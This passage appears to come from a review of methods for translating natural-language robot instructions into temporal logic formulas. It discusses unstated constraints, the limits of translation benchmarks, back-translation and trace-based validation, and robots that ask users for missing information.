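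These figures probably understate how much people leave out when they set objectives. The participants had just seen one correct performance, so they described what happened in it. Xu and Wu counted actions, objects and destinations, and had no category for things the robot must not do. People who ask for coffee seldom add that no vases should be broken. The figures could also overstate the omissions, because the participants were writing for another person and people may explain more to a robot.

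Translation benchmarks cannot detect omissions of this kind. Schön and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that the output is equivalent to the formula the user intends, but a test compares the output with a reference formula instead. For the sentence "bring coffee to the office", the reference is `eventually (coffee and eventually office)`, and a translator that produces it is marked correct. A translator that added `always (not decoration)` would be marked wrong, even if the user intended that condition.

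Better translation can therefore fix only part of the problem. Suppose a translator handles 97 of 100 requests correctly, but 30 of the 100 requests leave out something that matters. If translation errors and omissions are independent, about 68 of the formulas express what people want. A perfect translator would raise this to 70.

### Checking a translation without reading logic

Translating the formula back into English seems the most natural check. Bayat and colleagues have a program replace each operator in the formula with a fixed phrase. A language model adds an explanation, but the user approves or rejects only the fixed wording. This is sensible because a language model that has seen the request might describe what the user asked for instead of what the formula requires.

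The program uses fixed wording, so it renders `red until blue` as "red holds until blue holds". Many people believe that "until" does not require its second part to happen. A user who believes this could read the sentence without noticing the mismatch and approve a formula that requires more than they meant.

Language models can also check one another. When Schön and colleagues prepared training sentences for their translator, they had Claude Opus 5.5 reword sentences, then used a separate run of the same model to translate each reworded sentence into a formula. They kept the 96 per cent whose translation matched the original formula. This check removes careless errors with little effort, but it gives less protection against a misreading that both runs share.

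An example trace avoids the ambiguity of English, because the user sees events in order and judges only that run. But software that picks any run satisfying the formula will often pick one that looks acceptable even if the formula is wrong. Traces that distinguish between candidate formulas are more useful. PICK, a program by Prasad and colleagues, let novices choose formulas by judging such traces.

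When a language model writes the candidates, this method can miss conditions, because candidates written from the same sentence tend to leave out the same things. If none of them mentions decorations, the traces that separate them need not involve a broken vase. A designer could ask the model for extra candidates, each with a plausible condition that the user did not state. One would contain `always (not decoration)`, and the software would then show the user a robot that breaks a vase and delivers the coffee. The user's answer would supply the missing condition. Each extra candidate would require at least one more judgement from the user, so the model would have to guess well which conditions matter.

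*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that lets a robot learning from demonstrations ask for the information it lacks. If a person carries a cup past a laptop several times at very different distances, the robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person was concentrating on the cup. It then says it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after watching the robot. The method needs a list of features that might matter, and the robot can't ask about a feature that isn't listed. The method also relies on variation between demonstrations, which a single written instruction does not provide.

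Translation thus relieves people of writing formulas, but they must then approve formulas they did not write, which participants in the validation experiments did poorly. How hard this is depends on what the user sees. An English restatement of the formula contains only what the translator found in the instruction. The question-based translator by Schön and colleagues could instead show its answers as a short list, such as "must visit the office, yes" and "must avoid some place, no". A "no" would remind the user of a condition nobody had mentioned. Schön and colleagues did not test this option with users.

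The list would have to be short. The catalogue for the robot with numbered places covers eight kinds of requirement, which a user could read in a few seconds, but few people would read its 76 questions with fixed answers for every errand. An expert would also have to choose the questions beforehand, and if none concerned noise, reading the list would not remind a user that the baby is asleep.
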